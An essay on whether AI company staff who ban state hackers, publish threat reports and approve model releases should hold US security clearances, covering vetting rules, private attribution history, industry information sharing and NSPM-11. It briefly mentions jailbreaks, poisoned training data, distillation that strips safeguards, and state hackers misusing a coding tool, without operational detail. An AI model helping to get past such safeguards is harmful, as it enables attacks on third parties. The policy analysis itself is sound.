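# AI company staff as national security decision-makers without security clearances

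## Who takes these decisions and what a security clearance is

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models, and their employees decide who can use them. Some of these decisions affect national security. An employee who finds that hackers working for a foreign government have been using a chatbot to write malicious code has to decide whether to ban them, whom to tell and whether to go public. An employee who finds in testing that a new model could help someone build a weapon has to advise on whether to release it. Government officials who handle such questions normally hold a security clearance, which is the government's determination that it can trust a person with classified information up to a given level. As far as outsiders can tell, most of the company employees don't have one, and they answer to an employer.

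People disagree about whether it is a problem that AI company staff make national security decisions without security clearances, and about what to do. Some would leave the decisions with the companies if the companies report on them publicly. Others want company staff to get clearances, others want the government to decide, and others would rather rely on public law and outside audits. Much of the disagreement depends on what the jobs involve and what a clearance does for its holder.

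### The jobs and the decisions

Threat investigators look for malicious users. They typically start from a suspicious account or a tip from another firm, read what the user has asked the model to do, and connect the account to others through technical indicators, traces such as internet addresses, domains or file fingerprints. They may use this evidence to make an attribution, a judgement, stated with varying confidence, about who is behind the activity. The company then removes the accounts, which is called a takedown, and sometimes publishes its findings in a threat report. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had shut accounts belonging to five hacking groups, which they linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

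Other researchers test models for dangerous abilities before release. They give a model tasks such as finding flaws in software or troubleshooting work with a pathogen, and they try to get around its safeguards with prompts. They report their results to the people who approve releases, mostly senior managers. At OpenAI, a committee of the board has also had the power to delay a release since September 2024. Anthropic, for example, could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give real help to a person with basic technical training who wanted a chemical or biological weapon, so it released the model in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than it had used before. No law required the company to get government approval for that decision.

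Finally, the lawyers, policy staff and security managers who deal with agencies decide how much of a finding to pass on, and to whom. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool against about thirty organisations, and judged that the Chinese state was sponsoring them. Over roughly ten days it banned accounts, warned affected organisations and brought in the authorities. It told the public in November.

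Company staff make these decisions partly because they have the expertise. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, from the legal research institute LawAI, examines where the United States would find specialists for a national security crisis involving AI. It sorts them into eight groups, including people who evaluate and attack models, people who do data forensics and people who defend systems against adversaries, and concludes from interviews with practitioners that most of these specialists work outside government. The leading companies employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, while the government's teams are small and overstretched. This is better evidence that company staff understand the models than that they should make the decisions, because an engineer who knows exactly what a model can do may know nothing about what a foreign intelligence service plans to do with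 it.

### How a clearance works

US officials classify information at three levels, according to the harm its disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Access to some material is further restricted through compartments. The best-known example is sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which concerns intelligence sources and methods. People with a Top Secret clearance still need separate approval from the responsible agency to see compartmented material.

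For a private company the process begins with a sponsor. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, part of the federal rules for contractors, a company cannot apply on its own behalf. A government agency, or a contractor that already has clearance, has to put it forward because the company needs to see classified information for a contract or a bid. The government then decides whether to grant a facility clearance, the equivalent finding for a company. Without one, neither the company nor its employees may see anything classified. (The Department of Homeland Security has a separate procedure for firms in its programme for critical infrastructure.)

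The company must be organized under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who watches for insider threats must all hold personal clearances. The company must also disclose its foreign ties. If a foreign investor has the power to direct the business in a way that could expose classified information, the government can demand remedies before it clears the company. These range from a board resolution that excludes the investor from classified matters to physical separation of the unit that does the classified work. The company needs separate approval to store classified documents on its premises.

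The government considers individual employees after the company, though it can process some of them at the same time. eCFR's *Determination of eligibility for access to classified information for contractor employees* sets the conditions. The company must find that access is essential to an employee's tasks on a classified contract, and it must keep its requests to the minimum number of people. It may not use them to build "a cache of cleared employees". This may be the most important provision in the system for AI companies. A company cannot get clearances for its threat investigators just because one of them might some day need to read a secret report. It needs a classified contract that the investigators are working on.

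The employee fills in a long questionnaire, the SF 86, which covers past addresses, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and similar matters. The company's security officer may use it only to check that it is complete. Investigators then search records and, where necessary, interview people. The investigation is deeper for Top Secret than for Secret, and some agencies add a polygraph. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work and is responsible for 85% of the federal government's clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

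Next an adjudicator weighs what the investigators found against the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD-4. Its thirteen guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Adjudicators apply them to the "whole person", considering how serious and how recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, and whether anyone could use it for blackmail. Concerns under one guideline can be enough for a refusal, and lying on the form is a serious matter in itself. Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

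The guidelines on foreign influence and drug use are likely to cause difficulty for people in the AI industry. The first covers close relatives abroad, a flatmate who creates a risk of foreign pressure, and substantial business interests in another country. LawAI warns that the drug standards may disqualify or deter people from places like Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common. An adjudicator decides whether a person is an acceptable security risk. None of the thirteen guidelines concerns expertise, so the adjudicator has no reason to ask whether that person can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

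Under the contractor rule, someone with a clearance can see classified information only if she has also signed a non-disclosure agreement and has a need to know, meaning that her work requires that particular information. The checks continue for as long as she holds the clearance. DCSA used to reinvestigate people every few years. At the end of June 2026 it ended this practice, with a few exceptions, in favour of continuous vetting, which relies largely on automated record checks.

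### Secrecy for life, and the citizenship rule

The non-disclosure agreement is a contract between the employee and the US government, and it outlasts the job. Cleared people who write about their work may have to submit the text for prepublication review, so that officials can check it for secrets before anyone else reads it. The Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, describes this as a "lifelong responsibility" and applies it to contractors and to current and former employees. The requirement covers anything meant for public disclosure that is, or may be, based on protected information. The department counts telling even one person who lacks the clearance or the need to know as public disclosure.

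These duties date back to at least 1988, when GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, described a directive under which agreements for access to SCI had to include a prepublication clause. The Department of War's *Publication Security Review* (2021) explains that the department's review office, DOPSR, still handles books and articles by people who hold or once held clearances. DOPSR has warned authors that book-length manuscripts take several months. A threat report is much shorter and would presumably go faster. But before publishing her views on a hacking group, an investigator who had read secret reporting about it would have to consider whether her draft might draw on what she had read, and if so submit it for review.

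Citizenship is the strictest requirement for a clearance. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* states that non-citizens do not qualify. The exception is a Limited Access Authorization, for rare cases in which a foreign national has unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs and no suitable US citizen is readily available. It goes no higher than Secret, ends with the project, and excludes all intelligence information, which is the material a threat investigator would want. The applicant still goes through the deeper investigation that the government otherwise uses for Top Secret. The citizenship requirement therefore rules out a good part of the staff at companies that recruit researchers worldwide.

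### How long it takes

Agencies measure different groups in different ways, so the official figures should be read with care. The government-wide figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), published by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform. The figures for contractors, which would include AI company staff, come from a 2026 DCSA presentation to an advisory committee of officials and industry representatives, as reported by the trade site ClearanceJobs.

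| What the figure measures | Top Secret | Secret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole process, government-wide, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days | Performance Accountability Council |
| Background investigation only, all cases, April to June 2026 | 82 days | 57 days | Performance Accountability Council |
| Whole process, contractor staff, average of all cases, 2026 | 243 days | 197 days | ClearanceJobs |

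The relevant row is the one for contractors, whose clearances take about eight months for Top Secret and six and a half for Secret. More than half of that time passes after the investigation ends, while the case awaits or undergoes adjudication (126 days for Top Secret, 117 for Secret). At the committee's March meeting, industry had already complained about rising adjudication times, according to NISPPAC (2026).

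The government-wide trend is better. The Top Secret figure for the fastest 90% of cases was 220 days in the summer of 2025 and has since dropped by about a third, though the council's target is 75 days. Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable, because GAO found that much of the data agencies gave Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 understated how long the process took. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that DCSA hopes AI will help, but average times for contractors are not yet down to hours.

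These figures also all exclude the time a company spends finding a sponsor and getting its facility clearance. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) explains that the council starts counting when an agency begins collecting information from the applicant.

To shorten the wait, the government can grant temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, to a US citizen whose early checks turn up nothing adverse. Even so, a company that discovers a foreign hacking campaign cannot count on getting its investigators cleared in time to help with it. Anthropic's response to one such campaign in September 2025 took ten days. Government agencies face the same delays. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cyber defence agency, had about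 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September 2026.

### Who at the companies has a clearance

Some employees at some leading AI companies have clearances, because their firms have agreed to do classified work. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight such companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Under the contractor rules, any employee who handles classified information in the course of such work must hold a clearance, and so must the company. The fact sheet contains no count of cleared company staff. It also summarises NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 on AI in national security agencies, which creates a reserve of outside AI experts for the government to draw on. There have been proposals to clear many more company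 employees.

The companies also recruit from the intelligence agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November 2026. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been its global head of corporate security since August 2025. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025 whose members include Roy Blunt, a former senator, and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. It has also recruited intelligence veterans for "internal risk" roles, in which they watch the company's own staff.

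Most of these people are there to stop foreign spies from stealing the companies' technology. Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that people using false identities had applied for jobs, and OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Protecting the technology is a different job from deciding which users to ban or which model to release. Blunt and Cohen give advice. Nakasone is closer to the decisions because OpenAI named him in 2024 to the board committee that can delay a release, but he is a director, not an employee.

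A career in intelligence does not guarantee continued access to classified information. Access depends on a current need, and an employer can end it when an employee's work no longer requires it. A person whose eligibility has lapsed after a break in employment needs a new decision from the government. Former officers bring experience and contacts that may be very valuable, but they may not have seen anything classified for years.

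The people who decide on releases, takedowns and disclosures usually act without a clearance, without classified information and without public office. A person can lack one of these and still have another. An engineer on a defence contract may hold a clearance, but she knows only the secrets her contract requires, and she cannot repeat them at a meeting where uncleared colleagues are deciding whether to ban a user. Nakasone once held high public office and now has a private role. The word "usually" is necessary because the companies are not known to publish how many of their investigators or release managers hold clearances, so the claim rests more on how the rules work than on a headcount.

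SEAD-4 defines a "sensitive position" as one whose occupant could do material harm to national security, whether or not the work involves classified information. People in these positions go through the same adjudication as people seeking a clearance. But the definition covers only positions within an agency or in support of one, so it excludes a manager who approves the commercial release of a model with strong hacking abilities, even though that manager seems well able to do such harm.

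## The case for company judgement with public reports

Supporters of company judgement can accept that most company staff have no clearance, and argue that this often helps. An investigator who has never read secret intelligence can't reveal any and doesn't need a review office's approval, so she can publish as soon as her employer agrees. On this view, the companies should keep these decisions as long as they publish enough for others to judge the results.

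When a hacking group asks a chatbot for help, the record of the conversation is on the company's servers, and government agencies ordinarily learn of it only if the company tells them, either voluntarily or under a court order. The company can also close the account within hours of finding it, without anyone's permission.

The best scholarly defence of public reporting by companies concerns cyberattacks and predates chatbots. In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* (2019), law professor Kristen Eichensehr argues that private firms tend to accuse foreign governments sooner than the US government does, and in more detail. Their reports often include technical indicators that anyone who runs a network can use to look for the same attacker. A hospital or an allied ministry can read the reports without a clearance, and intelligence agencies don't have to reveal how they got their own information.

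Companies will also name culprits when governments would rather keep quiet, sometimes because those governments do the same things themselves. After the theft of US government personnel records came to light in 2015, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that you had to "kind of salute the Chinese", and that the United States would not have hesitated given the same chance. A government that accuses another state also faces pressure to follow up with sanctions or indictments, which can deter it from making the accusation. Companies face much less of this pressure.

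US officials have welcomed security firms' public reports on attackers. Ash Carter, then defence secretary, said in 2015 that when these firms "out a group of malicious cyber attackers, we take notice", according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The case for company judgement with public reports is stronger for takedowns and threat reports than for model releases. A company knows its own test results best, but if it misjudges them, a later public report won't undo what users have already done with the model.

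### Mandiant and the security industry

Today's threat reports follow a model set in February 2013, when the American security firm Mandiant accused Unit 61398 of the Chinese army of hacking 141 companies over seven years. Flaherty (2013), in *Private US firms take major role vs. cyberattacks*, reported that Mandiant's founder, Kevin Mandia, had not needed to consult diplomats or declassify anything. The US government already knew about the hacking, but the Obama administration wanted evidence it could use in talks with China without revealing its own investigations, and Mandiant supplied some. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, praised the report.

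Mandiant inferred that a hacking group it had followed, which it called APT1, was Unit 61398, because the two had similar missions, capabilities and resources and seemed to operate from the same area. Mandiant (2013) stated that it had used no classified intelligence, even for confirmation. eWeek's *Chinese Military Group Identified in Attacks on U.S. Networks* quoted the company's chief security officer, Richard Bejtlich, calling the result "the best you can get with unclassified sources". Mandiant also released more than 3,000 indicators, which were useful to defenders even if it had named the wrong unit.

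Some specialists were not persuaded. Jeffrey Carr, who ran the security firm Taia Global, agreed that China spied on the United States but wrote that Mandiant "simply did not succeed in proving" that the group and the unit were the same, according to Dark Reading's *Chinese Military Tied To Major Cyberespionage Operation*. China disputed the allegations. The US government publicly reached the same view as Mandiant in May 2014, when the Justice Department charged five officers of the unit with hacking American companies.

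Mandiant's independence is less clear. Eichensehr cites a journalist's account that the US government gave the company some of the information in the report. That could be consistent with Mandiant's statement if the material was unclassified, but it would make the report less of a private effort than it looked. Eichensehr warns that such help causes "accountability confusion", because other states can't tell whether a company is speaking for itself or for the US government.

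By publishing, Mandiant also risked losing much of its ability to follow the group, because hackers who know they are being watched change their methods. The company described the decision as painstaking for this reason. AI companies face the same trade-off whenever they expose a user they could have kept observing.

Later cases tested whether firms working separately would correct one another. In June 2016 the security firm CrowdStrike accused Russia of hacking the Democratic National Committee. Other firms soon agreed, the US government also blamed Russia in October, and a grand jury indicted Russian intelligence officers in 2018. Eichensehr sees this as a kind of informal peer review, in which rivals have an incentive to confirm or debunk each other's findings.

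Public attribution went less well after the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures. The US government blamed North Korea, but credible companies offered competing accounts, and the uncertainty lasted for weeks. CFR judges that this undermined efforts to hold North Korea to account. A private firm that gets such a case wrong, or goes public at a bad moment, does not have to deal with the diplomatic consequences. Mandia said in 2013, "We're security guys. We're not diplomats." Romanosky (2017), in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Attacks*, adds that an early accusation can push a government into responding before it is ready.

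### Takedowns on social media

*The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and Douek, 2021) traces social media companies' public reports on influence operations to anger among the public and regulators over Russian interference in the 2016 US election. By 2021, Facebook said it had removed more than 150 covert operations since 2017. The think tank Brookings used public announcements to count 147 takedowns by Facebook and Twitter between 2018 and 2020.

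Mandiant could only publish and advise its clients, whereas Facebook could remove the operation as well. AI companies have inherited this double role.

Facebook also acted against Americans. Axios' *Facebook says U.S. is the top target of disinformation campaigns* (2021) describes one network that a US marketing firm ran for its clients, including a pro-Trump organisation. Such cases are awkward for a federal agency, which answers to a president and must respect the constitutional protection of political speech. This may be the best example of a decision people would want a private company to take.

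But Facebook had help finding these networks. Its *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) credits outside partners or open-source reporting with helping to find at least 10 of the 17 networks it covers. Researchers and journalists could see the fake pages, but they can't see what a stranger types into a chatbot. An AI company therefore has a stronger claim than Facebook did that only it can act, and outsiders are less likely to notice what it has missed.

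### Sharing between AI companies

Public reports reach competitors too, but some findings, such as a working jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), are too dangerous to publish. The companies exchange these privately through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) outlines the voluntary agreement that all six signed in March 2025.

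The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data; attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons or hacking. When sharing information about attempted access or manipulation, members may include indicators and details of who is responsible. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and repairing its own weaknesses. An online comment titled *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complained that outsiders can't check whether or how the Forum enforces these limits, because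 the full agreement is not public.

These categories seem to suit hacking better than influence operations. A propagandist who has a chatbot write fake comments may not have broken into anything or bypassed a safeguard, and the Forum's examples of dangerous capabilities do not include propaganda. Yet propagandists also move between companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model, and gives such behaviour as a reason for publishing threat reports. The Forum has also experimented with briefing researchers at other member firms on OpenAI's reports.

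According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026, in the first year members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts about biology and hacking that could be used for good or harm. In May it said that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms. Neither publication describes a case in which one company's warning helped another stop an attacker, so it is hard to know how much the sharing has achieved.

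The best-known use of the Forum in 2026 concerned the companies' own products. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three firms were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, and the copy gains many of the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. This is a security problem because, if the developer releases the copy openly, anyone can download and alter it. It is also a commercial problem for the firms whose models are copied.

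### What antitrust law allows

The companies say they would share more if the law were clearer. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which can include exchanges of information. Courts judge many such agreements by their effects on competition, but they can treat an agreement to restrict output as illegal regardless of those effects. Sharing an attacker's internet address therefore carries fairly little legal risk, while jointly deciding to hold back a model is much riskier, even if the motive is safety.

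Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, asked Congress for guidance on antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that he also testified that members took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article also notes that the Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, or any start-up.

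Antitrust concerns about sharing threat information arose in cybersecurity before they arose in AI. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) notes that the statement does not cover information about prices or business details. Congress added statutory protection in 2015, but only for traditional cybersecurity. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, with two members of the House, introduced a bill to give similar protection to companies addressing AI security risks. To qualify, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and solely to address a listed risk. Just Security's two contributors favour the bill and helped develop an earlier proposal for it.

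The bill would also protect coordinated delays in releasing models if the companies notified the Justice Department first. Most of the opposition is to this provision. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that a September 2026 lawsuit accused the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. Guidance would probably be enough for most exchanges of threat data, though federal guidance does not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs.

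### The commercial motive

The main objection to private discretion is that a firm with products to sell chooses what to look for and what to publish. Mandiant took in about $100 million in the year before its report, up 60% from the previous year, and the report made headlines around the world. Eichensehr, who defends private attribution, accepts that accusing governments is good for business and that firms choose whom to accuse without a national strategy to guide them.

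That choice shows signs of bias. Romanosky and Boudreaux (2021), in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents*, observe that US threat intelligence firms avoid openly attributing operations to the US government, although a public database listed 22 incidents with at least some American sponsorship. They acknowledge that the number may be so small for several reasons. AI companies have a further conflict of interest, because every report of misuse is an admission that their product helped somebody do harm. A company may therefore prefer to publish the cases it caught early. Companies that supply the Department of War also have little commercial reason to look for misuse by American agencies.

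Defenders reply that governments are selective too, as Clapper's remark about the Chinese suggests, and that a firm will lose customers if its rivals expose its accusations as false. The second point is weaker for AI companies than it was for Mandiant. Several security firms could study the same hackers in their clients' networks, but usually only one AI company holds the prompts. Rivals can check the domains and files it publishes, and may find the same people among their own users. But they can't tell when it chose not to open an investigation or release a report.

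Defenders have a better reply, which is that companies can be independent of government. A security blog, Cybersecpolitics (2019), claimed that Google, FireEye and CrowdStrike were better at attribution than the US government would ever be, and more trusted. That is only an opinion, but the blog also quotes a study whose interviews suggested that collaborating too closely with government could backfire. Foreign readers who distrust the US government may still believe a company that shows its evidence, but they have less reason to if its investigators work from secret briefings.

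## The case for clearing company staff and opening classified channels

An investigator who works independently of government, using only her company's logs, may not know that a US agency has been watching the group she is about to ban, or that the dull questions in another account come from a foreign military institute. The agency can't tell her because she has no clearance. People who want to clear company staff argue that she will make worse decisions without this information, and that agencies need someone at each company with whom they can discuss it.

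Agencies lack the companies' technical expertise. Voluntary sharing between the two already faces hurdles, and the think tank CNAS (2025) expects it to become less adequate as the companies have more to lose from openness.

Release decisions suffer from the same gap. To judge how much a model would help a foreign hacking unit, staff have to know what the unit can already do, and the best evidence of that is often classified. The standard can be classified too. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" if its cyber abilities pass a threshold that uncleared staff at the company that built it can't read.

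Clearances could let company staff see the government's secrets, or let the government check that staff won't leak the company's own. Many proposals mix up these two purposes, perhaps because a clearance involves both a background check and access to classified information. Of the two, only the information helps staff decide which users to ban.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

Anthropic (2025) asked the White House on March 6, 2025, when officials were preparing a national plan for AI, to clear company staff and open "classified and unclassified communication channels" between the leading American AI companies and the intelligence agencies. Each side would use the channels to share cyber threat intelligence and anything it had noticed about malicious use of models, especially by foreigners. Anthropic also proposed that companies and agencies systematically monitor what adversaries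 can do, together with agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

Anthropic's request for clearances is one line: "Expedite security clearances for industry professionals to aid collaboration." Anthropic did not specify how many people should be cleared, which jobs they would do or who would sponsor them. It listed all of these measures under the security of AI companies, next to standards for protecting models from theft. It wanted the government to build its own team to test models for dangerous abilities, and to give that team access to classified computers. It did not ask for cleared staff to take over release decisions.

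Anthropic modelled the channels on information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, which grew out of a 1998 presidential directive on critical infrastructure and serve industries such as banking, electricity and health care. When hackers attack a member, it sends technical indicators to the centre. Analysts there warn other members, usually without naming the victim, so that they can check their own networks. Agencies add their own alerts. Most of this material is unclassified, so members' staff need no clearance to use it.

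Some centres also have a few cleared people. The banking centre has placed representatives with Top Secret clearances at the Department of Homeland Security's cyber operations centre, where they could read secret reports and press for versions that banks could use. This way, a small number of clearances can serve thousands of firms. The leading AI companies already exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, so Anthropic's proposal would mainly add a connection to the agencies.

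OpenAI has put more emphasis on building expertise in public institutions. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls for stronger public bodies that can test models before release and support independent assessments. It also calls for rules and investment to improve cybersecurity, and for joint action by companies and governments to control the pace of development. None of these aims concerns clearances. In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* had also offered tools, training and expertise to the bodies that oversee the government's own use of AI.

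OpenAI has also kept recruiting former officials. In November 2026 it appointed Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, as a senior counselor. Part of his role is to help its teams understand what national security institutions need, but he can't tell uncleared colleagues what a secret report contains.

### Clearances as protection against spies

The most sweeping call for clearances is meant to prevent theft and has little to do with informing company staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that China would steal the leading AI companies' models and research methods unless the companies adopted the security of a weapons programme. He wanted all research staff to hold clearances and work in a SCIF, a room built for handling the most sensitive intelligence. They would submit to extreme vetting, regular integrity tests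 and constant monitoring, and would have less freedom to leave their jobs. Cleared personnel would guard data centres cut off from outside networks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and protects government systems, or a similar body would keep testing the defences by trying to break in.

Aschenbrenner thinks this is possible only with the government's help, because a private employer can't threaten leakers with prison and doesn't know how foreign intelligence services operate. He cites an unnamed security expert who believed China could probably steal the most advanced models even after a crash programme by the companies, if it made the theft its top priority. He refers readers to a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND for the technical detail. The study sets out five levels of security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.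 The highest level is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The US government's failure to protect its own clearance files somewhat weakens the argument. Aschenbrenner's list of what state hackers have achieved includes the theft of 22 million of these files. Putting every AI researcher through the same system would add details of their debts, relatives and foreign contacts to a collection that spies already want.

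His 2024 finding that the companies did "basically no background-checking" is also out of date. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reported that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Companies can evidently do some of this work without clearances, though hiring figures don't show that they could stop a determined state.

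If Aschenbrenner is right about the threat, most research staff would need clearances, including people who never decide anything about users or releases, but if the purpose is better decisions, a few people at each company may be enough. The difference matters a great deal for foreign researchers, most of whom can't get a clearance. The NSA is considering limiting AI research on cryptography to cleared people, according to a Reuters report summarised in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026).

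### Partnerships under NSPM-11

Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is the closest thing to a US policy on channels. It gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center. The stated purpose is to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation.

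The partnerships "may include" six kinds of help:

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems
- assistance with personnel vetting
- security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive

The words "may include" leave the choice to the agencies and the companies. An agency could comply by helping to protect a data centre without warning a company about a user. "Personnel vetting" could mean sponsoring people for clearances, or only advising a company on how to screen applicants. Section 4(c) doesn't mention faster clearances or a classified channel, both of which Anthropic had requested the year before. President Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, and the annex may go further.

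The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. Outsiders can't easily judge the results, because section 4(c) doesn't require the agencies to publish anything and officials have said little about related arrangements. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of a new process between the government and AI companies remained confidential. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director described the agency's part in voluntary model testing but didn't name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. It may be reasonable to keep the threat intelligence itself confidential, but it is harder to see why the public shouldn't know which companies have such a partnership.

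About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were already working inside the NSA before the memorandum, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026). *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes them as cleared specialists who help to evaluate commercial models and make them safer for national security work, and suggests that NSPM-11 extends this approach to other agencies. According to the Financial Times, however, the NSA was using Anthropic's model for offensive operations, a rather different purpose. Neither account mentions the engineers passing warnings about malicious users back to Anthropic. The accounts show that an agency and a company can put their staff in one building, but the aim seems to have been mostly to let the agency use the company's product.

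Such cooperation also depends on politics. Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Elsewhere in NSPM-11, the president told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. The White House evidently recognized that a contract dispute could cut off warnings about hackers. But an exception at an agency head's discretion is still weak protection for a channel that both sides need in an emergency.

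Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the official best placed to change the clearance rules, because his office also makes him the government's Security Executive Agent, who sets the standards for granting clearances. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the president also put him in charge of a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Clayton could create a faster clearance route for AI company staff without waiting for Congress, though the investigations would still need people and money.

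### Bringing outside experts into government

A reserve brings company experts to the government's secrets for a limited time, rather than sending the secrets to them as a channel does. LawAI studied how agencies could bring experts in during a crisis when they would need help within days or weeks, such as an attack on infrastructure through a hidden flaw in an AI system.

LawAI found three promising ways to hire such people, each with a serious drawback. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow staff and share the cost with their employer, but the law excludes for-profit companies, including the leading AI developers. An agency can appoint someone as an expert or consultant, but not to do work that its regular employees already do. Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal federal hiring, allows a wider range of work but no cost sharing, so a company researcher might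 take a large pay cut. Even these expedited routes routinely take three to six months, not counting any delay over a clearance.

Many AI specialists own shares or options in their employers, which can create a conflict of interest in government work, and few would sell them to serve for a few weeks. Employers may also be unwilling to lend these specialists to the government, since a company will probably need its best security people during the same crisis.

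LawAI's most ambitious recommendation is a national reserve corps. The government would clear members in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. LawAI also suggests faster clearances in a crisis, more use of interim clearances, and agreement among agencies to accept one another's clearance decisions. It doubts that any of its proposals except the reserve could fill the gap alone.

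NSPM-11 took up this idea in section 5(b). It gave the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring policy, 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" a reserve of AI experts from outside government. The deadline was easy to meet, since an office can initiate efforts by writing a plan. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) relays the Washington Sun's account of a draft recruitment site that the office briefly put online on December 1, two months after the deadline. A spokesperson told the Sun that staff had published the draft by mistake, but that it did reflect the president's order. The work had begun, but the office was apparently not yet openly recruiting.

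According to the Sun, the draft invited technology workers to advise the Defense Department in emergencies while keeping their jobs. Applicants had to be US citizens with security clearances. If they must already hold those clearances, the requirement would exclude most of the people LawAI wants to reach, because a company can't normally get someone cleared without a classified contract. The reserve would then mostly recruit former officials and people at defence suppliers.

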